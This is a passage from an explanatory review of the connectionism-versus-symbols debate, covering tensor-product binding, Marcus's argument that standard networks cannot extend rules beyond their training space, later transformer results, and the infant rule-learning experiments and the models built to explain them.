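Smolensky wanted to keep symbolic descriptions of information but have a network process it by satisfying many loose constraints at once. He did not want networks merely to implement symbolic programs, because he thought such networks would be faster and cope better with hardware faults but would be "just as brittle" as other symbolic AI. If his approach works, it escapes Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

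Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin had rejected this solution earlier in 1990, in a reply to Smolensky's previous papers. They argued that a process can respond to the word "John" in a written sentence because the sentence literally contains that word, but the grid for "John loves Mary" does not contain John's vector as a separate part. A mathematician can recover the vector, but in their view something that is not physically there cannot cause anything. They also argued that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, not why every mind is.

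The first objection is much weaker against a network that includes a mechanism for unbinding. The recovered vector for John is then a real pattern of activity that can affect later processing.

The second objection is stronger, but symbolic theories have some difficulty with it too. It is easy to write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves the girl" and nothing else. Fodor and Pylyshyn claim only that a symbolic theory would have to "go out of its way" to explain a mind like that. A network with a general binding mechanism is in a similar position, since it can bind any of its fillers to any of its roles. Smolensky's theory still does not explain where the roles and fillers come from. Voegtlin and Dominey (2005) note in *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations* that somebody has to define them in advance. Marcus adds that tensor products only represent bindings, so a network needs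 further machinery to apply a rule to them.

*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models proposed as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and concludes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. This is partly because of the challenge itself. As *Systematicity redux* describes it, a network is inadequate if it fails to explain systematicity, and no alternative to symbols if it succeeds by implementing a *language of thought*, a symbolic code for thinking. Critics can therefore suspect any successful network of containing hidden symbols.

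In 2009, Frank and colleagues presented a network that they said understood sentences systematically without a symbol system, because it exploited regularities in language and the world. *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013) suggests that it may have learned symbols that nobody had noticed. The 2013 paper's network, which has no built-in symbols, learned to match sentences such as "the blue pyramid is on the green block" to objects in a scene. An analysis found that it stored and combined patterns much as a designed vector code would. McCoy and colleagues report similar structure inside seven language models. Even if this counts as implementing a symbol system, a network that learns its symbols explains how a system comes to have them, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument leaves open.

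### How many units a binding needs

Marcus compares how many units two schemes need to bind any of 128 instances to any of 4 variables. With one unit for each combination, the network needs 128 × 4 = 512 units. In the tensor scheme, 7 binary units are enough to tell 128 instances apart and 2 are enough for 4 variables, so the grid has 7 × 2 = 14 units and the total is 7 + 2 + 14 = 23. The tensor scheme also makes it easier to add a new instance, which needs only a new vector and no new units.

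The figure of 23 is too low if the network has to fill all four roles at once and recover every filler exactly. By Smolensky's theorem, that requires four linearly independent role vectors, but no more than two vectors of length 2 can be linearly independent. Also, one of the four two-digit codes is 00, which produces a blank grid for any filler. With four role units, the total rises to 7 + 4 + 28 = 39.

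That is still far below 512, but most of the saving comes from using a distributed code for the instances, and little of it from the tensor product. Four separate banks of 7 units, one for each variable, would also need just 28 units to hold the bindings.

Tensor products have a clearer advantage when there are more roles than role units. Separate banks run out, whereas a tensor scheme becomes gradually less accurate. Smolensky calculated that if the role vectors point in random directions, the average interference between two roles is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of role units. With 101 role units, by his formula, the total interference becomes as strong as the correct answer at about 13 bindings. He considered this estimate very conservative because many of the errors would cancel out.

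### What nesting costs

The serious problem is nesting. In "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", John is the agent of a clause that is itself the object of Bill's thinking. John's full role is therefore the product of two role vectors, and binding John to it adds a third dimension to the grid. Each further level multiplies the size again. For a filler vector of length f and role vectors of length r, an element at depth d needs f × rᵈ units. With Marcus's 7 units for fillers and 4 for roles, the numbers are:

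| Depth | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 4 | 28 |
| 2 | 7 × 4² | 112 |
| 3 | 7 × 4³ | 448 |
| 5 | 7 × 4⁵ | 7,168 |
| 10 | 7 × 4¹⁰ | 7,340,032 |

A list of symbols grows much more slowly because it uses memory only for the filled positions in a tree. Ten nested clauses of the form "Ann thinks that Bill thinks that…" contain 21 nouns and verbs. At 7 bits each, they take up 147 bits, plus a few to mark the grouping. The tensor scheme reserves space for every position, and a tree with four branches at every level has more than a million positions at depth 10.

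Marcus therefore thought tensor products implausible as an account of how people represent nested structures. At the depths people usually manage, though, the number of units needed depends heavily on the length of the vectors. At depth 3, Marcus's codes need only 448 units, while codes with 300 numbers for each filler and 20 for each role need 2.4 million.

### When patterns pile up

Distributed codes run into another difficulty when a network has to keep several items active on the same units. Marcus illustrates it with four codes:

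| Item | Code |
|---|---|
| a | 1010 |
| b | 1100 |
| c | 0011 |
| d | 0101 |

Activating a and d together produces 1111, and so does activating b and c together, so the pattern doesn't show which pair is present. This problem is called the *superposition catastrophe*. A local code avoids it by giving each item its own unit, but it needs more units than a distributed code.

The problem affected a model built by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. His networks read a sentence one word at a time and predict the next word. After "cats chase", an ideal network would activate every possible next word, such as "mice" and "dogs". In a 1988 version, Elman gave each word a random code of ten binary digits. With codes like these, the average of all the nouns looks much like the average of all the verbs. Elman reported that after five passes through 10,000 sentences, the network was "still making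 many mistakes".

Tensor products reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose a network stores the letter pairs ab and cd using the roles "first" and "second". The sum records that a and c came first and that b and d came second, which is equally true of ad and cb. The same confusion arises in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example about John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Smolensky removes it by choosing better roles, such as "comes before b" for a and "comes before d" for c. But these roles are compounds, so this solution again requires larger grids.

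How much superposition matters also depends on the length of the vectors. Marcus's four codes clash because a + d happens to equal b + c. With long random vectors, two different small sets are very unlikely to have exactly the same sum, so a network can usually identify the items in a small set from their sum. This gets harder as the number of items grows.

### Codes that never grow

Some connectionists tried to encode nested structures in vectors of a fixed size, so that deeper nesting would not require larger vectors. Jordan Pollack's *recursive auto-associative memory*, or RAAM, published in 1990, compresses two vectors into one of the same length. To encode "John loves Mary", it could first combine the vectors for "loves" and "Mary", then combine the result with the vector for "John". A second part of the network reverses the process, recovering the two halves at each step. Backpropagation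 trains both parts together to reproduce the input. Since each compressed vector has the same form as the input vectors, the network can feed it back in and build deeper trees with no additional units.

Pollack trained a RAAM network on seven phrases, which contained 15 different structures, counting their parts. The network compressed each structure into 10 units. According to Voegtlin and Dominey, he then found 31 other structures that the network could encode and recover, 12 of them ungrammatical. The network had therefore done more than memorise, but 31 is very few compared with the enormous number of trees that the same word classes can form. Voegtlin and Dominey add that RAAM networks are hard to train, and that retraining one on new structures may erase those it already has.

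They blame the training method more than the idea. Their own version uses linear units, which output their weighted sums unchanged. The code for two features together is exactly the sum of their separate codes, so the network can combine features it learned separately. They report a capacity orders of magnitude higher than that of Pollack's version.

But no training method can remove the limit on how many structures a fixed-size code can represent uniquely. Ten units that can each take 256 distinguishable values have about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible states. The five word classes Pollack used can form about 3.1 × 10²⁴ different binary trees with 21 words, so some of these trees must share a code. A computer's memory is finite too, but an engineer can add more without changing the program. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that adding units to a network changes its connections, and so changes the machine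 itself.

*Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum* (Blank, Meeden and Marshall, 1991) explains that a network can operate on a RAAM code as a whole. Ordinary symbol structures lack this property. A Lisp program, for example, has to step past the first three elements of a list to examine the fourth. The philosopher David Chalmers demonstrated operations on whole RAAM codes in 1990 with a network that turned the codes of active sentences directly into the codes of the corresponding passive ones, without first extracting the words. His result is the best answer to Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection, because the arrangement of the words affected the output even though the code contained no separate words.

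Tony Plate's *holographic reduced representations*, from the 1990s, keep Smolensky's multiplication but compress the resulting grid. Plate adds up the grid's entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges, an operation called circular convolution. For John as agent, this reduces the nine entries to the three numbers 1, 1 and 2. The new vector is the same length as the original ones, so the network can bind it to another role and nest structures without additional units.

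The compression loses information. Binding the filler 011 to the role 110 also gives 1, 1 and 2, although the filler and the role have swapped places. Plate made such confusions rare by using long random vectors, but unbinding still produces only a noisy copy of the filler, and each additional binding makes the copy noisier. The scheme therefore needs a separate "clean-up" memory, which grows with the vocabulary, to compare the copy with every known item and choose the closest.

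### Compact rules and shared codes

The strongest argument that symbols are compact concerns rules more than storage. For example, a rule can make a sentence from any noun, any transitive verb and any noun. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, the rule and 1,100 vocabulary entries cover 100 million sentences. One more noun adds a single entry and 200,100 sentences. If the grammar also lets a sentence contain another sentence, the number of possible sentences is unlimited, while the rule's description stays the same length.

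However, a rule saves space only where the cases are alike. "Add -ed" is compact, but English speakers still have to store "went" and "sang" separately. A fair comparison of storage should also count the mechanism that applies the rule. A network can reuse one mechanism across cases too, since a single circuit for multiplying vectors can bind any filler to any role. A network that needs a new unit for every combination is the least efficient form of connectionism, so it is little guide to how many units other networks need.

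Connectionists claim that networks economise in a different way, by needing no separate rule to connect similar items. In a trained network, items with similar uses develop similar codes, so what the network learns about waiters will partly apply to cooks. In a symbolic program, the label "waiter" is arbitrary, and Blank and colleagues note that the program would work just as well if "xyz" replaced it everywhere. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that symbolic theories can also analyse concepts into features and measure their similarity. But the designer of a symbolic system has to specify how similarity should affect its behaviour, whereas in a network the effect follows from the overlap between the codes.

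Overlap between vectors can also cause errors, and Smolensky's mathematics shows when. Exact unbinding requires only the roles to be independent, so fillers can be as similar as the designer likes. But if the roles "agent" and "owner" have overlapping vectors, learning about one will help with the other, and the network will also tend to mix up who fills them unless it computes a separate unbinding vector for each.

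## Marcus's argument that standard networks cannot generalise freely, 1998 to 2001

A network may be able to represent a rule but never learn it from examples. Marcus argued that the standard networks of the 1990s had this weakness whenever training left part of their input unused. He held that they could learn to apply a rule to the cases covered in training but could not extend it to other cases the way people can.

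### Copying four digits

The central example in *Relations between Variables* is a small guessing task:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test | 1111 | ? |

The people Marcus asked answered 1111, because they took the rule to be "copy the input". But the last digit is 0 in all four examples, so "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fits equally well, and it gives 1110. (One sentence in the chapter describes the last column as always 1, but the table shows 0.) Marcus trained a network with three hidden units on inputs ending in 0. When he gave it 1111, it generally returned 1110.

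Marcus had already reported a larger version in 1998, with strings of ten digits. After training on all 1,024 possible strings, the network copied every one. When he trained it only on strings ending in 0, which are the even numbers in binary, it did not learn to copy the last digit of odd numbers. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, the number of hidden units or the number of hidden layers made no difference.

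Marcus accepted that the network's expectation of a final 0 was reasonable, since no training string ends in 1. But he argued that people draw a different conclusion from the same data. He had checked this for the task only by asking people informally, but he also cited experiments on other tasks, including some with infants.

Marcus used the term *training space* to describe where networks succeed and fail. An input is inside the training space if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. If a network is trained on 101 and 011, for example, 111 is inside the training space because each position has held a 1. In the copying task, 1111 is outside because no training input had a 1 in the last position. Marcus accepted that networks can often generalise inside the training space, but claimed that they cannot extend a rule like copying beyond it.

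### Why the network never learns to copy the last digit

The reason lies in the equations of backpropagation. For a connection that leads to an output unit, Marcus gives them as:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The sending unit is the one at the start of the connection. The factors output × (1 − output) come from the S-shaped function that most networks of the time used to calculate activations.

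The fourth input unit is at 0 in every training example. For connections from an input unit to a hidden unit, the error signal is a sum passed back from the output units, but the procedure still multiplies it by the input unit's activation. For the fourth unit, the result is always zero, so its connections keep their random starting weights. When 1111 switches this unit on, its effect on the rest of the network is arbitrary. Marcus calls this *input independence*, because training on the other inputs does not affect these weights.

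The fourth output unit has a target of 0 in every example. Suppose its output is 0.6 at first, and a hidden unit connected to it has an activation of 0.5. The error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight changes by 0.1 × −0.144 × 0.5 = −0.0072. Later examples push the weight in the same direction, until the output stays close to 0 whatever the input. The calculation doesn't involve the other three output units, so even if they copy their digits perfectly, this has no direct effect on the weights leading to the fourth. Marcus calls this *output independence*, and the two properties together *training independence*.

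A hidden layer doesn't solve the problem. Errors from all the output units adjust the same hidden units, so learning to copy the first three digits can give the hidden layer useful features. But the network still has to learn how to get from those features to the fourth output, and it learns this only from the fourth output's own error. Marcus calls hidden units "quasi-input nodes" because they act as inputs to the output units. Adding more layers doesn't help, because the last layer always has the same problem.

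The Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together, also has this limitation. Like backpropagation, it changes each connection in proportion to the input unit's activation and ignores the other output units.

Marcus's smallest network, which holds the whole number in one unit and multiplies it by one weight, has no such difficulty. The training inputs, read as binary numbers, are 10, 4, 14 and 0. Only a weight of 1.0 copies them all, and one non-zero example would be enough to find it. The same weight also copies 15.

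But such a network can learn very little else. It couldn't learn a telephone directory, for example, because the numbers follow no pattern. Marcus also saw no obvious way for it to join a suffix to a verb.

So generalisation depends on how many units represent each variable, which is separate from whether the code is local or distributed. Marcus illustrates this with models of how children predict which side of a balance beam will go down. One model has a separate unit for each possible number of weights on a peg, from one to five. It could not generalise to six weights, because six would need a unit that it had never used. Another model represents three weights by setting a single unit to 3.0, so a new number only needs a new value on a unit the model already uses.

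### Familiar units, new rule

*Relations between Variables* describes a simulation that tests whether the network failed only because the fourth digit was unfamiliar. Marcus added a fifth input unit as a switch. The network had to copy the four digits when the switch was on and invert them when it was off, turning 1110 into 0001, for example. He trained it to invert all 16 strings but to copy only those ending in 0. It still failed to copy 1111, although its fourth input and output units had each been on and off many times during the inversion training.

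Marcus got the same result when he trained a network to copy all ten-digit strings and then to reverse only the even ones. The network did not extend reversal to the odd ones. Whether an input lies inside the training space therefore depends on the rule.

People can easily extend reversal to new items. After seeing that W X H becomes H X W and H K X becomes X K H, they infer that S O C becomes C O S, and they can do the same with unfamiliar squiggles. Comparing people with the network is a little unfair, because people have reversed things before and may only need to recognise the task. But the network had also practised with the last digit, and this practice did not help it with a new rule.

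Marcus found a similar weakness in Elman's word-prediction network. He gave each word its own unit and trained the network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". He then gave it "a blicket is a", which people complete with "blicket". The network predicted "rose" or "tulip" with some random starting weights and made no strong prediction with others. Also training it on "the bee sniffs the blicket" didn't help. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help either, because a network trained on 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

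These sentences are artificial, but many ordinary ones also require a link to a specific earlier word. To understand "Dweezil loved himself", a listener has to connect "himself" with a name that may be new. Similarly, anyone told that Dweezil is the sibling of Moon knows that Moon is the sibling of Dweezil. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's influential 1986 model of family trees could not have inferred this about new people, because it needed a new unit for each of them. Hinton trained it on 100 of 104 facts about two families, and it got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another, but those four were about people who also appeared in the training facts.

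### The scope of the argument

The argument is narrower than the slogan "networks can't learn rules". It depends on four conditions:

- The rule applies to everything in its domain and is *one-to-one*, so each new input needs a new output. Copying a string and adding "-ed" are both one-to-one. Deciding whether a number is odd is not, because it has only two possible answers.
- The network uses several units for each variable.
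- Each input unit has only two values, or at least a small fixed set of values.
- The learning rule is *local*, which means that it adjusts each connection using only information available at that connection.

Marcus chose one-to-one rules because a network can't follow them by sorting new inputs into familiar categories or by reusing a memorised answer. He left open what happens with other rules. He also noted that Smolensky and colleagues were working on learning rules that were not local in this sense, but he thought it was too early to judge them.

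The limitation matters only where people generalise freely, which they don't always do. Marcus cites a 1996 experiment in which people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the researchers secretly altered the visual feedback at one or two locations. People adjusted their movements at those locations, and adjusted less the further away a target was. A network with training independence might model this kind of learning well.

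Marcus derived the result from the equations only for inputs fixed at 0. If an input stays at some other value, the weights leading from it do change. For that case he relied on simulations to show that the network still doesn't learn how the input relates to the output.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, later proved a similar result for some simple linear networks. Suppose that the inputs x and y are each either +1 or −1, and that a network has to learn 2x + 3y from examples in which y is always +1. The function 2x + 3 fits the examples just as well. They showed that, if the starting weights are small enough, the network learns a function very close to 2x + 3, which barely depends on y. When y is −1, its answer is therefore too high by about 6.

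Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, proved a broader version of Marcus's criticism. It covers fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. If these networks are trained on a rule about how symbols are related, they do not extend it to symbols absent from training, however many examples the training includes. This holds even for judging whether two symbols are the same, which is not a one-to-one rule. With a separate unit for each symbol, the pair CC shares no active units with AA, BB or AB, so training on those pairs does not teach the network to group CC with the pairs that match.

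### Registers and rhythms

*Relations between Variables* lists five things that a system needs if it is to generalise freely:

- a way to distinguish variables from instances
- a way to represent relations between variables, such as y = x + 2
- a way to bind an instance to a variable
- a way to apply operations to any instance
- a way to learn relations between variables from examples

The one-weight copying network has all five, but it can perform so few operations that Marcus looked for alternatives.

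One problem with tensor products and similar codes is that a pattern of activity does not by itself store a binding once the input has gone. Marcus preferred registers like those in a computer. A single unit connected back to itself can work as a simple register. With the right weight, an input of 1 sets it to 1, an input of 0 sets it to 0, and an input of 0.5 leaves it unchanged. It also keeps its value when the input stops. Marcus suggested that the brain might have registers made from such circuits, or might store values inside individual cells, for example by changing which genes are active.

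People can remember a fact after a single experience, which is one reason to think that the brain has something like registers. Someone who usually parks in lot L but parked in lot E this morning can remember to walk to lot E, despite a strong habit of going to lot L. This shows that people have memory they can update quickly, but mechanisms other than registers could also provide it.

Other researchers proposed *temporal synchrony*, in which units for variables and instances switch on and off rhythmically. A variable and an instance are bound if their units are active at the same points in the cycle. For "Sam sold a book", the units for "Sam" and "seller" would be active together, and those for "book" and "thing sold" would be active together at a different point. Keith Holyoak and John Hummel built a system of this kind that can generalise the copying task.

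The main limitation is the number of bindings, since researchers typically estimate that a brain could keep fewer than ten such rhythms apart. Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde, who developed one of these models, argued that this limit could explain why people can handle only a few things at once in rapid reasoning. But synchrony can't explain long-term memory, because people probably remember millions of facts about who did what to whom. Marcus thought synchrony might help the visual system group the parts of an object, but doubted that it was as important for language and thought.

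Registers and rhythms only hold bindings, so the brain would also need operations that use those bindings. Marcus had a "hunch" that the brain has a stock of basic instructions, such as "copy" and "compare", that work on anything a register can hold. He did not know what most of these instructions would be or how the brain would combine them, so his proposal was much less developed than his criticism of networks.

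### Elman's reply

In a 1998 reply, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Elman argued that "generalising outside the training space" could mean two very different things.

Generalising freely could mean dealing with a feature that the network has never perceived. Elman thought that networks should fail at this, because animals do. People can't see infrared light, and cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them. He added that the "new" words in an experiment with infants consist of features that infants have often heard elsewhere, whereas most networks have no experience outside the simulation. Giving each word its own unit makes the problem worse, because every new word then becomes a new feature. Elman considered this encoding unrealistic, and said that researchers used it for convenience or to deliberately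 make learning difficult.

This is a good reply to the "blicket" simulation, since a real new word is made of familiar sounds, but a poor one to the copy-or-invert simulation, where the network had plenty of training on every digit.

The phrase could also mean using a familiar word in a new position, which Elman found more interesting. He trained a network on a small artificial language with 1,030 possible sentences. In his 1,000 training sentences, "boy" was sometimes the subject but never the object. After 5,000 training steps, the network still gave "boy" a low rating as the next word after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps, it treated "boy" as acceptable there. By then it had learned that "boy" occurs with many of the same verbs as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", which it had seen as objects.

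When Elman continued the training, the network stopped predicting "boy" as an object. He regarded this as a strength, because some combinations that learners never hear are ungrammatical. English speakers say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice", and they must learn this partly from never hearing the second.

In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus replied that this was a different task from the one he had set. "Boy" was a familiar word, so it was inside the training space. Several words could correctly follow "the girl talks to", so the network only had to learn which class of words fits there. "A blicket is a" has a single correct answer, which changes with each new word.

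Marcus had also seen a network retreat in this way, but drew the opposite conclusion. He trained a network on sentences in which John and Bill each love Mary and Susan. It then predicted both "Mary" and "Susan" after the new phrase "John blickets", with activations of about 0.70. Further training on "John blickets Susan" strengthened its prediction of "Susan" and weakened its prediction of "Mary". People who hear this sentence repeatedly don't start to think that "John blickets Mary" is ungrammatical. Because the network learns only from word frequencies, it will eventually treat any combination missing from its training as ungrammatical, which is right for "disappeared" and wrong for "blickets".

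Marcus also rejected distributed codes as a general solution. He argued that a new item may still have a feature that training never used, and that overlapping codes make it hard for a network to predict several words at once. He added that if a carefully chosen code did solve the problem, the solution would come from the code rather than the network.

### Networks that learn sameness

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, tried a type of code that is now standard. They agree with Marcus that networks cannot generalise if each unit stands for one item or one yes-or-no property, because the weights from an unused unit stay untrained. They instead gave each item a vector of random numbers, so that every item uses all of the units and a new item is a new pattern on units whose weights are already trained. In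 some runs they also *pretrained* the vectors, adjusting them to encode several made-up properties such as "is blue".

They tested the networks only on items that had not appeared in training:

| Task | Training needed |
|---|---|
| Decide whether two items are the same | Over 1,000 examples for near-perfect accuracy |
| Continue a sequence of the form ABA after seeing only A | Tens of thousands of examples |
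| Decide whether two pairs are alike, in that both match or neither does | Over 20,000 examples, or over 10,000 with pretrained vectors |
| The same task, reusing a network that had learned to compare two items | Better than chance with no further training, near-perfect within 2,000 examples |

In the last task, Geiger and colleagues connected the parts of the network by hand, so it did not have to learn that the problem consists of three comparisons. The networks were also trained on many more examples than people in similar experiments, who typically get between a few dozen and a few hundred.

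Only the ABA task directly tests Marcus's claim, because the others have two possible answers and so are not one-to-one. In the ABA task, the network has to follow an item it has never seen before with any different item, then return to the first. A standard word-prediction network could not do this, because it would have no trained output unit for the new item. Geiger and colleagues therefore had the network produce a vector, and a separate step picked the item with the closest vector.

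This succeeded in reproducing new items, but it may not count as generalising outside the training space. In the version they highlight, each item is two numbers, and the new items are the same kind of random vectors as the old ones. A network could learn to reproduce points throughout the region those vectors occupy without learning a rule that works beyond it. Vectors with much larger values would be a stricter test.

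Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, help explain why studies of this kind disagree. They find that whether a layered network judges sameness abstractly or is affected by irrelevant details depends on how "richly" it learns, meaning roughly how much training changes its internal features.

### Whether newer networks escape the argument

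Random and pretrained codes drop the assumption that each unit has only a few possible values. Their success supports Marcus's point about the older codes, because changing the code made the difference. But he had expected a well-chosen code to be credited to something innate, which doesn't fit codes that a network learns or random vectors. Geiger and colleagues say that an advocate of symbols could claim that their networks have learned symbols, but they think this would confuse the original debate more than clarify it.

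*Weight sharing* means using the same weights in several places, so that a network no longer learns each part of the input separately. Critics of early drafts of the 1998 article suggested a simple version, in which a device moves along the string and passes one digit at a time through a single copying connection. Marcus agreed that this would copy any string, but said it was just a way of running the program "repeat for each digit: copy the digit". On his definition, a network that treats every digit alike is following an algebraic rule.

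Transformers share weights across positions and also compare the items at different positions. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, with enough varied examples, a wide enough one-layer transformer can learn a large family of rules about how symbols are related, including same and different, and apply them to new symbols. This works because the comparisons show which positions hold the same symbol, and this pattern is identical for AA and CC. The proof covers a simplified case in which only the last layer learns and the answer is a number, so the network never has to produce a new symbol.

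Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that a transformer will generalise as people might expect. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers to multiply two inputs that could each be +1 or −1, but left out the case where both are −1, for which the correct answer is +1. The transformers learned a function close to "add the two inputs and subtract 1", which fits all the training examples but gives −3 for the missing case. As in Marcus's copying task, more than one rule fitted the training examples, and the network learned one that differed from the intended rule on other inputs.

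Copying new symbols is especially hard. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that transformers got worse at this as the vectors for the symbols gained more dimensions. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so learning to copy A, B and C changes the weights in ways that hardly affect D. The result is very similar to training independence, even though no symbol has its own unit.

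They solved the problem by giving each attention component one trainable number, b, and adding b times the incoming vector to the component's usual output. In a linear version of the four-digit network, this would mean adding b times each input digit to the matching output digit. Since all four digits share b, errors on the first three would increase it, and the fourth output would then follow its input too. The solution is a built-in connection for copying, which supports Marcus's view of what was missing.

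The connection may not have to be built in. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that some attention components in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had developed a similar pattern of weights through ordinary training on text. They also trained new copies of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, with and without their changes, which added 288 parameters to the model's 117 million. The changes reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a much larger one. The smaller gain on the larger collection suggests that more data can partly make up for the missing connection.

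## Do infants and adults learn abstract rules? The evidence from 1999 to 2026

Marcus's argument about networks matters for psychology only if people extend rules to items unlike the ones they learned from. Adults seem to do this with words such as "blicketing", but they have had years of practice with language. In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants do it after hearing two minutes of nonsense syllables. Their experiment became the best-known evidence that rule learning starts early, and other researchers built about a dozen computer models to explain the result. Two large attempts to replicate the result have since failed, the second in September 2026.

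### Two minutes of "ga ti ga"

The infants heard a speech synthesiser produce three-syllable "sentences". Half heard only sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the other half heard only ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". There were 16 sentences, and each played three times.

The test sentences contained only new syllables, so knowing which syllables tended to follow each other in training would not help infants recognize the pattern. A light flashed to one side of the infant while a speaker repeated a sentence such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe" until the infant looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed. Infants often look longer when something surprises them, so an infant trained on ABA should look longer during "wo fe fe" than during "wo fe wo".

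The infants looked longer when the pattern was new, but they might have recognized the pattern from the consonants alone. In "ga ti ga", the "g" is voiced, meaning the vocal cords vibrate, and the "t" is not. The same is true of "w" and "f" in "wo fe wo". The second experiment removed this clue by using only voiced consonants in the training sentences. Infants might also have merely noticed whether a syllable occurred twice in a row, so the third experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain such a repetition.

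| Experiment | Patterns | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, new pattern | Infants who looked longer at the new pattern | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 | 1.13 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, consonants controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 | 0.76 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 | 1.19 |

*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the effect sizes, which express the difference in looking time relative to its variability. They are large by the usual standards of psychology.

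Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn relations between variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They did not deny that infants also learn statistics. They gave the same task to an Elman network, which failed because it trains the connections to each output unit separately ("training independence"), so what it learned about the training syllables did not carry over to new ones.

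Marcus and his colleagues acknowledged that the third experiment still had a gap. An infant could tell AAB from ABB by checking only whether the last two syllables matched. But they argued that even this requires storing one syllable and comparing it with the next, which most network models of language at the time could not do.

### Overlap that the network learns

McClelland and David Plaut replied in the same year. They agreed with Marcus that a network can apply earlier learning to a new item only if that item activates some of the same units. But they pointed out that this overlap can arise in the hidden layers, whose codes the network learns, even if it is absent from the sounds themselves. Infants have heard a great deal of speech by seven months, from which they could have learned such codes.

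They suggested several ways this could happen. Infants might register whether each syllable is louder or softer than the one before, which would give old and new sentences a common code. They might also register whether each syllable is the same as the last. AAB would then become "same, different" and ABB "different, same", and an ordinary statistical learner could distinguish the two. Infants might even learn during the test that the new syllables have the same roles as the old ones.

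Marcus answered that he had designed the experiments to remove overlap, and that people often have to generalise to items that share nothing with earlier ones. This is a good answer to models with a separate unit for each word, but it doesn't rule out that infants had learned useful codes before they came to the laboratory. The experiments also didn't control every property of the sounds. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, measured the recordings from the second experiment and found that the syllables lasted between 217 and 415 milliseconds. In both pairs of test syllables, A was about 70 milliseconds longer than B. A was also the longer syllable in nine of the 16 training sentences, so an infant could have used length as an unreliable clue.

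The suggestion about sameness supports much of Marcus's position, because a mechanism that can compare any two syllables, including new ones, performs an operation over variables by his definition. But McClelland and Plaut argued that a statistical learner could use the mechanism's output, and that infants might have learned to make the comparison.

### What makes the models work

*A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) compares existing models of the infants' behaviour, most of which are neural networks. Several models appear to succeed, but their success usually depends on a feature that the infants' situation didn't obviously provide.

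Mark Seidenberg and Elman first trained a network on 120 syllables to report whether each syllable was the same as the previous one. They then trained it to output 0 for ABA sentences and 1 for ABB sentences. With new syllables, its outputs were below 0.01 for the two ABA sentences, and 0.85 and 0.62 for the two ABB sentences. The network had therefore learned to tell the patterns apart, but only after training on labelled examples of both, whereas each infant heard just one pattern and was given no labels.

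Marcus objected that the rule was hidden in the teacher, which applied "if x = y then output 1, else output 0" to every pair of syllables. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’*, replied that correcting a network according to a rule does not turn the network into a rule. Marcus agreed that the network didn't implement one, but maintained that the whole system did, because it included the teacher. Seidenberg and Elman had the stronger argument, since a teacher can use a rule to mark answers that a pupil reaches in some other way. A more damaging, practical objection is Alhama and Zuidema's point that the model doesn't explain where an infant would get a signal for sameness.

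Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes used a network with one set of input and output units for the training syllables and another set for the test syllables. After training, they froze the weights between two of its inner layers and let the rest continue to change during the test. This preserved what the network had learned about the pattern while the other weights adapted to connect the new syllables to it. The model implements McClelland and Plaut's last suggestion. Its predictions were closer to the correct syllables when the sentences followed the familiar pattern. But Marcus found that if he looked only at the most active output unit, the network switched back and forth between the two patterns. The network also needed several exposures to the test sentences, and the model doesn't explain how a brain would select which connections to freeze.

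Thomas Shultz's network had a single unit for each of the three positions in a sentence and represented each syllable by a number. It learned to reproduce whole sentences, and it made larger errors on sentences with the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus saw this as a case he had already allowed for, because a network with one unit per variable can easily learn to copy. Marius Vilcu and Robert Hadley later found that the network did not work by copying. They also found that it failed with some other sets of syllables and with numbers outside the training range, so it did not generalise freely.

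Shastri and Shawn Chang used temporal synchrony to bind syllables to positions. For "le di le", the training signal switched on the units for both the first and the third position each time "le" sounded. The network learned the pattern itself, but the training signal already encoded the match between the first and third syllables. Marcus had no objection to this model in principle, since he regarded it as an implementation of variables.

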